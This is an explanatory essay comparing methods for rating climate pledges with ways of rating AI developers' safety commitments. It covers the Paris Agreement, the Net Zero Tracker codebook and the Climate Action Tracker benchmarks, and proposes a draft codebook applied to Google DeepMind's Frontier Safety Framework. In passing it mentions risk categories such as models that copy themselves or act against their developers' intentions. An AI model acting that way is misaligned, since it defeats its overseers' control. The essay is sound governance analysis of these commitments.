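# Climate Pledge Assessment Methods as Models for Rating AI Commitments

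## Climate pledges, AI safety commitments and what it means to rate them

A climate pledge is a public statement by a government or company of how far it will cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and by when. International climate policy has relied largely on such pledges since the Paris Agreement of 2015, and several independent organisations publish ratings of them. They judge whether a country's target is strong enough, whether a company's target is clear enough to be meaningful, and whether the country or company is on course to meet it. Since 2023 the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made public promises about testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and withholding them if the risks are too great. Raters have begun to grade these promises too, but their methods are newer and less settled. Writers on AI governance have compared it with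 climate governance, but none seems to have proposed using climate rating methods for AI commitments, so it is an open question how many of those methods would work.

### From negotiated limits to self-set pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set negotiated limits on emissions. Article 3, which the Asia Pacific Energy Portal reproduces, required industrialised countries to keep their emissions within "assigned amounts", with the aim of cutting their total to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no such limits. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, called the Kyoto regime unsuccessful and the Paris Agreement a decisive break with it, in which pledge and review replaced targets and timetables.

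Under pledge and review, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Article 2 of the *Paris Agreement*, which like Kyoto is a treaty under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), sets the shared goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to stay within 1.5°C. Article 4 requires each country to submit an NDC every five years, and a public registry holds them all. Each NDC must go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the country chooses the number. Kyoto obliged a country to stay within its limit, while Paris obliges it to have a pledge "that it intends to achieve" and to pursue policies with that aim, so a government that tries and falls short has not broken the agreement.

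This softness had a purpose. *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics* argues that nobody can force the major powers into drastic cuts, and that a treaty removes one of the biggest barriers to cooperation when it stops trying to divide the cuts among countries. The article expresses much less confidence that the treaty can deliver, because governments often announce lofty aims and then avoid hard decisions.

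Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets and can choose easy ones, and no official has the job of telling them so. Governments hold a global stocktake every five years, but it assesses only their collective progress. Independent raters took on the job of judging each country.

### Net zero and the carbon budget

Article 4 is also the source of the net zero idea. Countries agreed to aim, in the second half of this century, for a balance between the greenhouse gases that people emit and the amount that sinks such as forests take out of the air. Some emissions can continue as long as removals match them. A net zero target applies that balance to a single country or company and sets a date for reaching it. *Estimating countries' additional carbon accountability for closing the mitigation gap* counts 148 countries, responsible for 88% of global emissions, that have proposed a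 net zero target or a similar one.

Physics links a temperature limit to a maximum total of carbon dioxide emissions, because warming from carbon dioxide rises almost in a straight line with the total amount that people have ever emitted. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) put the slope at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes and calculated what remains for 1.5°C. Human activity had caused 1.24°C of warming on average over 2016–2025, and future changes in other emissions should add about 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or around 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of the decade. Subtracting the roughly 213 billion tonnes emitted between then and the end of 2025, and a further 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, leaves 130 billion tonnes after rounding for an even chance of staying within the limit. At the 2025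 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that lasts a little over three years.

Climate scientists call this quantity the remaining carbon budget, and people disagree about how to divide it. An equal split among roughly 8.2 billion people gives each about 16 tonnes. Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Fairness and Growth*, used equal cumulative emissions per head, which counts a country's past emissions against its share and so is harder on countries that industrialised early. National allowances vary with the formula, and *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025) traces much of the variation to the moral choices behind the formulas. Physics can determine the size of the budget, within a margin, but not who should get which part.

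### What AI developers have promised

In July 2023 several leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, especially in relation to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. In three looser commitments, they promised to work toward sharing information on risks, to prioritise research on societal harms, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

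A second set followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company would use the framework to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. The companies also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

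People now call such a document a frontier safety framework. It lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do when they appear. OpenAI had one in 2023, its Preparedness Framework. Like the Paris Agreement, the Seoul commitments set a common procedure and let each pledger fill in the contents. Companies choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments "as appropriate". But the Seoul commitments have no shared limit, like the one in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, against which anyone could compare the separate thresholds.

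All the promises now in force are voluntary. The 2023 commitments have no end date. The companies intended them to last until regulation covers "substantially the same issues", but named nobody to decide when that has happened. The document is now in a government archive, but the Seoul signatories affirmed all eight of its promises as current best practice, so those companies are still on record as supporting them. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* page (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons. A developer's working commitment is therefore the latest version of its own framework, and a rater has to check which version that is.

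### Ambitious, well formed, kept

A rater can assess a pledge's ambition, meaning how much the pledge would achieve, or demand of the pledger, if kept. The Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates governments, has a "Highly insufficient" category, and many of the countries in it have policies and commitments that lead to rising emissions. The 2023 AI commitments that mention particular models cover only models "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that released a new model only as powerful as GPT-4 would not have been committed to red-teaming it or publishing a report on it. The Seoul definition is wider because it includes models that match the most advanced ones.

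Integrity depends on whether a pledge has the features that make it credible, such as interim targets, full coverage, a plan and regular reporting. A distant net zero date with no plan may be very ambitious and still score badly on integrity. *Estimating countries' additional carbon accountability* cites estimates that warming could stop at 1.7–1.8°C if countries met all their NDCs and net zero targets, but at 2.4°C if only the countries with credible pledges are counted. For AI, the Seoul text supplies its own criterion, that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Suppose one company promises to act when a model "substantially raises" the risk of a biological attack, and another specifies the test and the score that will trigger action. Only the second commitment meets the criterion, even if the first company is more cautious.

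Delivery is whether the pledger does what it pledged. Under Kyoto, checking this meant comparing a country's emissions in 2008–2012 with its assigned amount. AI commitments can seldom be checked so simply. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relays a Politico report from late April 2024, about six months later, that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. A company in that position could answer that it was late but had not broken its commitment. To judge that answer, a rater would need to know exactly what the company had agreed to and by when.

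A pledger can keep a weak pledge in full. For example, a hypothetical country emits 100 million tonnes a year, is heading for 120 million under its existing policies, and pledges to stay under 130 million. It will keep its pledge without any new policies. A second country, also at 100 million, pledges to reach 50 million and gets to 60 million. If countries are rated only on whether they keep their pledges, the first passes and the second fails, even though only the second has cut its emissions.

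The second White House commitment is an undemanding pledge. Its heading refers to sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, but its operative promise is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards, which can facilitate information sharing but does not have to. A company that joined such a body and shared very little could fairly claim to have kept its promise. Self-set thresholds weaken a more serious commitment in the same way. A developer that sets its threshold for intolerable risk high enough can keep the Seoul promise to halt without ever coming close to having to halt.

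Scoring only delivery was less of a problem under the Kyoto Protocol, because countries had negotiated their emissions limits before anyone checked whether they met them. When countries or companies write their own pledges, a rater who scores only delivery rewards those who promise little and gives the others a reason to promise less next time.

### The missing target

Ambition is the hardest of the three to rate, because it requires comparing the pledge with something outside it. Climate raters can make this comparison through a series of conversions. Scientists express methane, nitrous oxide and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the planet equally over a hundred years, so emissions from different countries can be added together. Forster and colleagues put the world total at 56.8 billion tonnes for 2024. Models then link emissions to temperature, so a rater can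 also work backward from 1.5°C to what one country ought to emit in a given year.

The chain is weaker than it looks. National inventories for 2023 come to 45.7 billion tonnes, against 56.3 billion by the main method Forster and colleagues use, mostly because governments count extra growth in managed forests as their own removals, though rising carbon dioxide helps cause that growth. The remaining budget for 1.5°C could be some 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller depending on how far other emissions fall, a margin larger than the budget itself. There is also disagreement over fair shares. But in all these disputes the parties can state their positions in tonnes, so a rater can calculate how much a given disagreement would change a country's grade.

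AI safety has no such unit. The Seoul commitments allow a company to define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Two companies can therefore both comply while setting thresholds that nobody can place on one scale. If one doubles its red-teaming and the other secures its model weights more tightly, the two steps can't be added together, and there is no accepted estimate of how much either lowers the chance of a disaster.

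It is unclear whether AI safety commitments should be added together as emissions cuts are. A deep cut in one country makes up for the same tonnage of excess emissions in another, but a careful developer does not obviously make up for a careless one if a single badly guarded model can cause the harm. This is an inference from the nature of the risk, and it will not hold everywhere. Safety tools that one company builds and shares may well protect other companies' customers.

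Governments could remove part of the difficulty by agreement. The 1.5°C limit was a political decision that drew on science, and governments could likewise decide what level of AI risk they will tolerate. They have made a start. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, countries aimed to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society in time for the French summit. But raters could use the temperature limit only because scientists had measured how much warming a given amount of carbon causes. Without a comparable relation between safeguards and harm, raters could not use a shared limit on AI risk to work out what any one company should do. This gap matters much less for rating integrity and delivery, since a rater can check whether a threshold is testable, or whether a company published its promised report,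 without knowing how much safer either makes the world.

### Who does the rating

The main climate raters divide the work among themselves:

- The Climate Action Tracker grades governments' targets, policies and climate finance.
- The Net Zero Tracker records the net zero targets of countries, regions, cities and large companies, and what those targets contain.
- The Science Based Targets initiative approves companies' emissions targets that meet its published criteria.
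- The UN Environment Programme adds up the national pledges each year in its Emissions Gap Report and compares the total with the Paris limits.

The AI side is newer, and its raters are mostly small non-profits:

- The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives leading developers letter grades.
- SaferAI, based in France, scores how developers manage risk.
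- The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether the Seoul signatories have published the frameworks they promised.
- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the contents of the published frameworks without grading them.

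## Recording what a pledge contains

Before a rater can grade a pledge, someone has to find it and record its contents in a form that allows comparison with other pledges. The Net Zero Tracker, run by four organisations including Oxford Net Zero and the NewClimate Institute, does this for more than 4,000 governments and companies. The organisations publish their procedure in enough detail for others to try it on a different kind of pledge.

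### From public documents to coloured lights

The tracker's team decides whom to include before looking for pledges. *Methodology* (Lang, Hyslop and colleagues, 2024) lists every country in the UN climate convention, all the states and provinces of the 25 highest-emitting countries, all cities of more than 500,000 people, the 2,000 largest listed companies and the 100 largest private ones. Each gets an entry whether or not it has a net zero target.

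The fixed list lets the tracker count those without pledges. In *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, the tracker's fifth annual report, Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025) found that 1,245 of 1,987 listed companies had a net zero target or something similar, and that 424 had no emissions target of any kind. A database of pledges alone could not have produced either share. The fixed list also makes withdrawals visible. National net zero targets covered at least 74% of world emissions in September 2025, 13 percentage points less than a year earlier, mainly because the United States had abandoned its target.

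Coders then look for evidence, using only public sources such as the organisation's website and documents, press releases and news articles. Straub and colleagues explain that the team chose this rule partly to encourage openness. A coder starts by searching for phrases from a set list, such as "net zero", "carbon neutral" or "climate positive", and goes on to the other questions only after finding one. Coders record the targets and policies in effect on the day they look. If a government has announced a policy that starts later, they enter the date it takes effect.

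The coders are several hundred volunteers. They attend a training session and follow a codebook, which fixes the questions and possible answers so that different people record the same pledge in the same way. A second coder then analyses every entry. In an earlier version of the tracker, the two coders recorded identical results in 94% of cases.

Agreement of 94% is good, but raw agreement can overstate how clear a codebook is. Suppose the right answer to some question is "no" for 90% of companies. Two coders who answered at random in that proportion would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example, kappa would be (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, which is respectable but much less impressive than 94%. Lang and colleagues report only the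 raw figure, and they don't mention whether the second coder could see the first coder's answers.

Language is a harder problem. The team assigns documents to fluent speakers where it can, but has none for some languages, and people writing in other languages may not use terms such as "offsetting" in the same way. Straub and colleagues attribute part of the recent growth in Asian companies' targets to the tracker's improved reading of non-English sources, so a higher count does not always mean that companies are pledging more.

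On its public pages the tracker converts some of the answers into green, orange and red lights:

| Question | Green | Orange | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed plan | Meets all four conditions | Meets one to three | No plan found |
| Reporting | At least once a year | Less often | No reporting found |
| Carbon credits | Rules them out | Allows them, with at least one condition | Allows them without conditions, or does not specify |
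| Gases (governments only) | Carbon dioxide and at least one other | Carbon dioxide only | Not specified |
| Value chain (companies only) | All of it | Part of it | None of it, or not specified |

Carbon credits are emissions cuts or removals that a pledger pays for elsewhere and counts toward its own target. Scope 1 emissions are a company's own, scope 2 emissions come from the energy it buys, and scope 3, or value chain, emissions come from its suppliers and customers. To get a green light on planning, a pledger must explain how far it will apply each measure, cover all three scopes in its target, schedule regular reviews, and estimate how much the measures will cut emissions and by when.

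Lang and colleagues warn that a target with many green lights is not necessarily a good one. Some green lights are also easy to get. For example, a region whose target covers carbon dioxide and methane but leaves out nitrous oxide still gets a green light for gases.

### The starting line

The tracker applies a stricter test to regions, cities and companies. Since 2022 it has checked their targets against integrity criteria that it took from a UN expert group, the International Organization for Standardization and the UN-backed Race to Zero campaign, whose own entry requirements gave the set its name, the "starting line". A target meets the starting line if:

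- the region, city or company has formally adopted it, not just proposed it;
- the net zero year is 2050 or earlier;
- it comes with an interim target;
- a published plan explains how the pledger will meet the interim and final targets;
- the pledger publishes a progress report every year;
- the pledger states clearly how it will use carbon credits, and on what conditions;
- it covers all greenhouse gases;
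- for companies, it covers the whole value chain.

The tracker waives the 2050 date for places outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on grounds of fairness.

In the 2025 stocktake, only 7% of company targets (90 of 1,245), 6.5% of regional targets (14 of 216) and 4% of city targets (13 of 337) met every criterion. A year earlier, the share was 5% for companies and 3.5% for regions, and the city share was the same. The regional increase amounts to only seven or eight more regions. As of early October 2026, the 2025 edition still seems to be the latest.

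These numbers are low partly because a pledger must meet all the criteria at once. If companies met each of eight criteria 70% of the time, independently, fewer than 6% would meet all eight. Real companies that meet one criterion tend to meet others too, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the overall figure can be 7% even when companies do fairly well on single criteria. Of the companies with net zero targets, 69% have some kind of plan, and Straub and colleagues found them relatively strong on adopting targets formally, setting interim targets and reporting every year. They do worse on what the target covers and on explaining their use of credits. Among regions, nearly a third of the targets cover only carbon dioxide, and nearly 60% lack annual progress reports.

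The rater does not need to know how many tonnes anyone ought to emit, so the method avoids disputes over fair shares. The exception is the 2050 date, which comes from the science of when world emissions must reach net zero. The drawback is that the interim target criterion treats a 5% cut by 2030 the same as a 50% cut. Straub and colleagues also say that they assess targets and their robustness, not whether anyone is carrying them out.

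### A codebook for AI commitments

Because AI safety has no shared numerical target, a method that doesn't need one is a natural place to start. Nobody seems to have published a codebook of this kind for AI commitments, so the fields and colour rules below are a draft modelled on the tracker's.

The draft needs a list of developers before it needs fields. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twenty companies that had made the Seoul commitments and twelve that had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, so at least eight signatories had published none. A database of frameworks would miss those signatories, and one of signatories would miss any developer that never signed. To follow the tracker's approach, a rater would choose companies by something other than their promises, such as the computing power used to train their largest model.

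| Field | Green | Orange | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models and uses covered | Defines the models; covers use inside the company as well as release | Covers only some models or uses | Not specified |
| Trigger | A named test and the result that counts | A dangerous ability, in words | None |
| Promised action | Specific measures for every trigger | A process, or examples of measures | None |
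| Date | A deadline for every action | A deadline for some actions | None |
| Responsible person | A named person or post | An unnamed body | Nobody |
| Reporting interval | Public report at least once a year | Less often | No regular public report promised |
| Exceptions | Rules them out | Allows them on stated conditions | Allows them freely, or does not mention them |
| Outside review | Requires it | Allows for it | None |

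Some of these fields have close climate counterparts. Reporting carries over almost unchanged, and exceptions take the place of carbon credits, because both let a pledger satisfy the wording of a pledge without doing what most readers would expect. The trigger differs, because a net zero target comes due in a particular year, whereas most promises in a safety framework come due only if a model is found to have a certain ability, which could happen soon or never. METR noted in its original comparison of August 2024 that every policy it studied used thresholds of this kind. Deadlines in these frameworks are therefore usually tied to events, such as "before release", so the date field has to accept events as well as calendar dates.

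Twenty developers and eight fields would give 160 entries, few enough for two people to code all of them separately. If they matched the tracker's 94% agreement, they would disagree on about ten entries and could publish those with their reasons.

### Coding Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a useful test because it is long, detailed and often updated. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, is the newest of the four versions listed on the company's website, the earliest from May 2024. AGORA's entry for the original version, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, marks it as defunct and includes a note that the summary is awaiting review by a second editor, so at least one AI archive already uses a second reader.

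The framework covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the combined risk from models that speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions. For each, Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", the abilities at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April update added lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Coded with the draft, the framework looks like this:

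| Field | Code | What the framework contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models and uses covered | Green or orange | Frontier models on release; some uses inside the company |
| Trigger | Orange | Dangerous abilities in words, without test scores |
| Promised action | Orange | A recommended security level for each critical level; a review process for other safeguards |
| Date | Orange | Approval before outside release; no interval for "periodic" risk assessments |
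| Responsible person | Orange | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Reporting interval | Red | No promise of regular public reports |
| Exceptions | Orange or red | Weaker security if the company judges it adequate |
| Outside review | Orange | Outside experts "as needed" |

The reporting entry is easy to get wrong. Google DeepMind promises to review the framework at least once a year, but the review goes to the company's own governance bodies, so entering it as annual reporting would be a mistake. The company also "aims" to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but such notices would be neither regular nor public.

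The trigger entry matters more in practice. The critical level for cyberattacks, for example, is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google uses test results and expert judgment to set alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels. The framework gives no numbers for these thresholds, and Google may change one if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. In October 2026 Google released the model Gemini 4 Argon. According to safety report passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model without safeguards was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological weapons information, and it added safeguards. An outsider could not tell from the framework's wording alone whether the model had reached either level.

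Careful coders could disagree about whether the framework covers internal use. One might enter green because Google DeepMind requires approval before "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to automate AI research. Another would point out that this requirement applies to only one of the four kinds of risk. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the company requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model externally, and it explicitly exempts internal use and further development. It argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its staff. Orange seems the better answer, but the main problem is that the draft combines several questions into one. Separate entries for release, internal use and continued development under each kind of risk would remove most of the disagreement.

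The exceptions field is harder to fix. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for models at each critical level, but accepts less if it judges existing security to be adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It also accepts less if it judges that the benefits of publishing the model's weights outweigh the risks. When deciding whether to release a model to the public, it may consider that a rival's equally capable model is already available with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. A coder who follows the tracker's rule for carbon credits, under which one condition is enough, will enter orange. Another could reasonably enter red, because the company itself decides whether each condition holds.

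Google DeepMind openly argues that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, which is a serious reason for the comparison with rivals. Yet if every developer had the same clause, each could cite the others' weak security as a reason for its own. A better rule would give orange only where an outsider could check the condition. For example, "only for a named list of testers" would pass, but "if we assess the security as adequate" would not. The framework gets red under that rule.

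### Silence, form and imitation

The tracker deliberately treats a missing statement as a missing commitment, which can mislead. A company that has never mentioned carbon credits gets the same red light as one that plans to buy them without limit. The rule would be badly unfair if many companies were cutting emissions without announcing it, a practice known as "greenhushing". Straub and colleagues report that some analysts suspect this, but that NewClimate Institute research on a group of firms in 2024 found no evidence that it was widespread.

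The Google DeepMind example suggests that the problem would be larger for AI. The framework is rated red for reporting, yet the company has published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro and then the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The red rating is still defensible, because a company that reports without having promised to can stop without breaking a promise. But the rating should be labelled "no promise found", because "no reporting" would be false.

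Companies can also make promises outside the main document. After critics attacked the short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". The tracker accepts news articles as evidence, so a coder following its rules would change the reporting entry from red to orange. A remark to a journalist would then count as much as a published policy. A field recording the status of each pledge would help distinguish the two. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, one of the tracker's partners, does something similar in a separate scorecard for countries, which counts a target in law as more binding than one in a policy document.

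AI companies are also justified in leaving some details out of their pledges. A company that published its exact security measures would help anyone trying to steal its models, so a codebook should record who is responsible and how often the company reports, and leave the technical details to confidential review.

The tracker's method can reward form over substance. A two-page statement every year would get a green rating for reporting, while a 217-page report that nobody had promised leaves the entry red. Totals can also hide changes in what companies pledge. Straub and colleagues counted 104 climate targets among the 30 largest food and agriculture companies in January 2025 and 106 in July. Between the two counts, the companies dropped ten targets due before 2030 and added none, while adding fifteen for 2050 and removing three. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dropped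 targets may never have been credible, but assessors can detect such changes only if someone keeps the old wording.

Colours can also miss improvements. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, identifies a higher security standard for misuse risks as one of the two main changes in April 2026. This doesn't change the colour in the draft codebook, because the company still only recommends a level. Orange is so broad that seven of the eight entries could be orange, so the colour should always appear with the sentence that justifies it and a page reference. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) already works partly this way, summarising companies' dangerous capability tests and citing pages in their safety documents.

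Once a codebook is public, companies can write documents to fit it, and AI companies already have a template that could help them do so. In November, METR (2025) released a template framework with example language and blank sections, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on a California transparency law. METR said it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The template is meant to help companies comply with regulation, but a company could fill in the blanks and improve its coded entries without changing anything in its laboratories.

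How much it matters that companies write pledges to fit the codebook depends on the field. If a company names a responsible executive only because the codebook has a field for one, the executive is still responsible, and outsiders know whom to question. The practice does much less good for a trigger, because a company can copy a precise-looking test and set the threshold too high to be reached. A rater could guard against this by asking when the company last used each clause. The Future of Life Institute's sheet contains one such piece of evidence, a record that a model had crossed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. A threshold that has already forced a company to respond is unlikely to be there for show.

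## How the Climate Action Tracker derives a benchmark from a temperature limit

The Climate Action Tracker grades governments on whether they are doing enough to hold warming to 1.5°C, so unlike the Net Zero Tracker, it has to decide how many tonnes each country ought to emit. Two research groups, Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute, run the project. When it began in 2009, its only benchmark was an estimate of each country's fair contribution. The project's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) explains that this was no longer enough because, by many studies' estimates, some countries could fairly keep emitting at high levels, but the carbon budget is now too small to hold warming to 1.5°C if they do.

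In September 2021 the project therefore added a second benchmark, and it now uses both. A modelled domestic pathway is the path a country's emissions would follow within its borders, whoever pays for the cuts, if the world met a temperature limit at the lowest total cost. The fair share range is the spread of published estimates of a country's fair level of emissions. It reflects the cuts the country is responsible for, wherever they take place.

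### The cheapest route, country by country

The pathways come from integrated assessment models, computer models that link energy, land use, the economy and the climate to calculate the cheapest way to reach a given outcome. The Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways* describes 414 scenarios from 13 such models, published alongside a 2018 report on 1.5°C by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Warming in these scenarios ranges from 1.5°C to more than 4°C. To count as compatible with 1.5°C, a scenario must keep warming below 1.6°C throughout the century and below 1.5°C by 2100.

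Some scenarios meet that condition by removing very large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The tracker's team discards those that exceed what the IPCC thought sustainable. It excludes any scenario that removes more than 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050 through bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. It also excludes any in which new and replanted forests remove more than 3.6 billion tonnes a year on average after 2050. Five billion tonnes is about an eighth of the world's current annual carbon dioxide emissions. The filter tends to make the benchmark stricter in the near term, because emissions have to fall sooner if less carbon can be removed later.

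The models give results for five world regions, so the team has to work out what each region's result means for its countries. It first adjusts every scenario to match recorded emissions in 2015. Then it divides each region's emissions among the countries. For agriculture, each country simply keeps the share it had in 2015. For energy, industry and waste, the team assumes that emissions intensity, meaning emissions per unit of GDP, gradually converges on a single regional value in 2100:

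intensity in year t = intensity in 2015 × (regional intensity in 2100 / intensity in 2015)^((t − 2015) / 85)

Two invented countries have economies of equal size. In 2015 the first emits 0.8 kg of carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP and the second 0.4 kg, and both are heading for 0.1 kg in 2100. The formula puts them at about 0.55 kg and 0.31 kg in 2030. If a scenario allows the pair 1,000 million tonnes (Mt) that year, the first country gets about 640 Mt and the second about 360 Mt. The real calculation is messier because energy emissions fall below zero well before 2100 in most scenarios, so the team has to shift and rescale the curve. The formula is a reasonable guess at how quickly each economy can change, but it gives the first country a larger allowance because its economy started out dirtier, which has nothing to do with fairness.

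Finally, the team adds up the sectors and groups the scenarios by the warming they lead to. Three groups have at least a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, 3°C and 4°C respectively, and a fourth has a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. The median pathway for a country in each group becomes the country's threshold for that limit. Half the scenarios in the 2°C group therefore allow the country more emissions than its 2°C threshold, so a target slightly above the threshold may still match many of them.

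The Climate Action Tracker acknowledges that the models show rich countries reaching net zero later than they could. The models rely heavily on forests and other land outside those countries to absorb carbon, and they keep fossil fuels in use for longer than sector-by-sector studies suggest is necessary. The team therefore treats the pathways as an upper limit on rich countries' emissions.

In September 2023 the team began using newer pathways, based on the scenario database of the IPCC's sixth assessment report, in its country updates. The method page mentions the change but still describes the 2018 scenarios, so an outsider can't tell whether details such as the 5-billion-tonne limit still apply.

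### Forty studies of fairness

Because governments disagree about fair shares, the tracker's team collects effort-sharing studies, in which researchers choose a principle of fairness and calculate how much each country could emit under it. The Climate Action Tracker describes its database as including more than 40 studies the IPCC used, plus newer work and the team's own calculations. The published list has 40 entries. The team uses 21 of them in full and two in part. It excludes six because they allowed too much to be emitted in 2050, five because they contained only a baseline, three because they covered only carbon dioxide from energy, and three for other problems, such as faulty data.

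The studies fall into seven categories:

| Category | What determines a country's allowance |
| --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Its past emissions |
| Capability or need | Its wealth or level of human development |
| Equality | Equal emissions per person, either at once or after a period of convergence |
| Equal cumulative emissions per person | Equal total emissions per person over time |
| Responsibility, capability and need | Past emissions and wealth, with a right to develop |
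| Capability and cost | Equal costs, or equal loss of welfare, relative to GDP |
| Staged | The stage a country has reached, with stricter commitments at later stages |

Each category counts equally, however many studies it contains. If one category has three estimates for a country and another has twenty, each of the three gets almost seven times the weight of each of the twenty. This prevents a popular research method from dominating the result. The team then orders the weighted estimates from lowest to highest and cuts off 5% of the weight at each end. The remaining 90% is the country's fair share range.

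The range is often very wide. The Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort* describes the previous method, under which one country's range for 2030 ran from about its 2000 emissions to below zero. A negative allowance means that, on some views of fairness, the country has already used up its share and must pay for cuts elsewhere to offset whatever it still emits.

### The same-effort test

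A target inside the range is fair according to at least some of the studies, but it may still be insufficient. If every country chose the most generous estimate of its own fair share, total emissions would be far too high. The tracker's team therefore applies the same-effort test, working out what would happen if every pledge required as much effort as the one being rated.

*Comparability of effort* explains the calculation most clearly, and the 2021 method keeps the principle. The team adds up the bottom ends of all countries' ranges to get a best case for the world, and the top ends to get a worst case. It then finds where a global pathway for a given limit, such as 2°C, falls between the two. If the pathway falls 40% of the way up, each country's 2°C threshold is 40% of the way up its own range.

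Suppose that the world consists of two countries, both invented. Country A has a fair share range of 400 to 1,000 Mt in 2030, and Country B has a range of 100 to 300 Mt. The best case for the world is 500 Mt and the worst case is 1,300 Mt. If the 2°C pathway allows 820 Mt, it lies 40% of the way up, because (820 − 500) / (1,300 − 500) = 0.4. Country A's threshold is then 640 Mt and Country B's is 180 Mt, which add up to 820 Mt. Suppose also that the 1.5°C pathway allows 660 Mt, or 20% of the way up, and the 3°C pathway 1,020 Mt, or 65%. The thresholds for Country A are then 520, 640 and 790 Mt, and its possible grades look like this:

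| Grade | Warming if every country made the same effort | Country A's target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Limited to 1.5°C | Up to 520 Mt |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below | 520–640 Mt |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C | 640–790 Mt |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C | Above 790 Mt |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C | Above a further threshold for 4°C |

Country A pledges to emit no more than 700 Mt. That is halfway up its range, so some researchers would call it fair. But if Country B also chose the halfway point, it would emit 200 Mt, and the total would be 900 Mt. That is more than the 2°C pathway allows but less than the 3°C pathway does, so the pledge is rated "Insufficient". It would be compatible with 2°C only if Country B did more than its equal share.

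The team has used a two-thirds chance for the 2°C, 3°C and 4°C thresholds since 2021. Before that, it used 50%. For 1.5°C, the 2021 document gives a two-thirds chance in one passage and 50% in others. The working definition is probably 50%, the figure in the passage that explains the 2021 changes.

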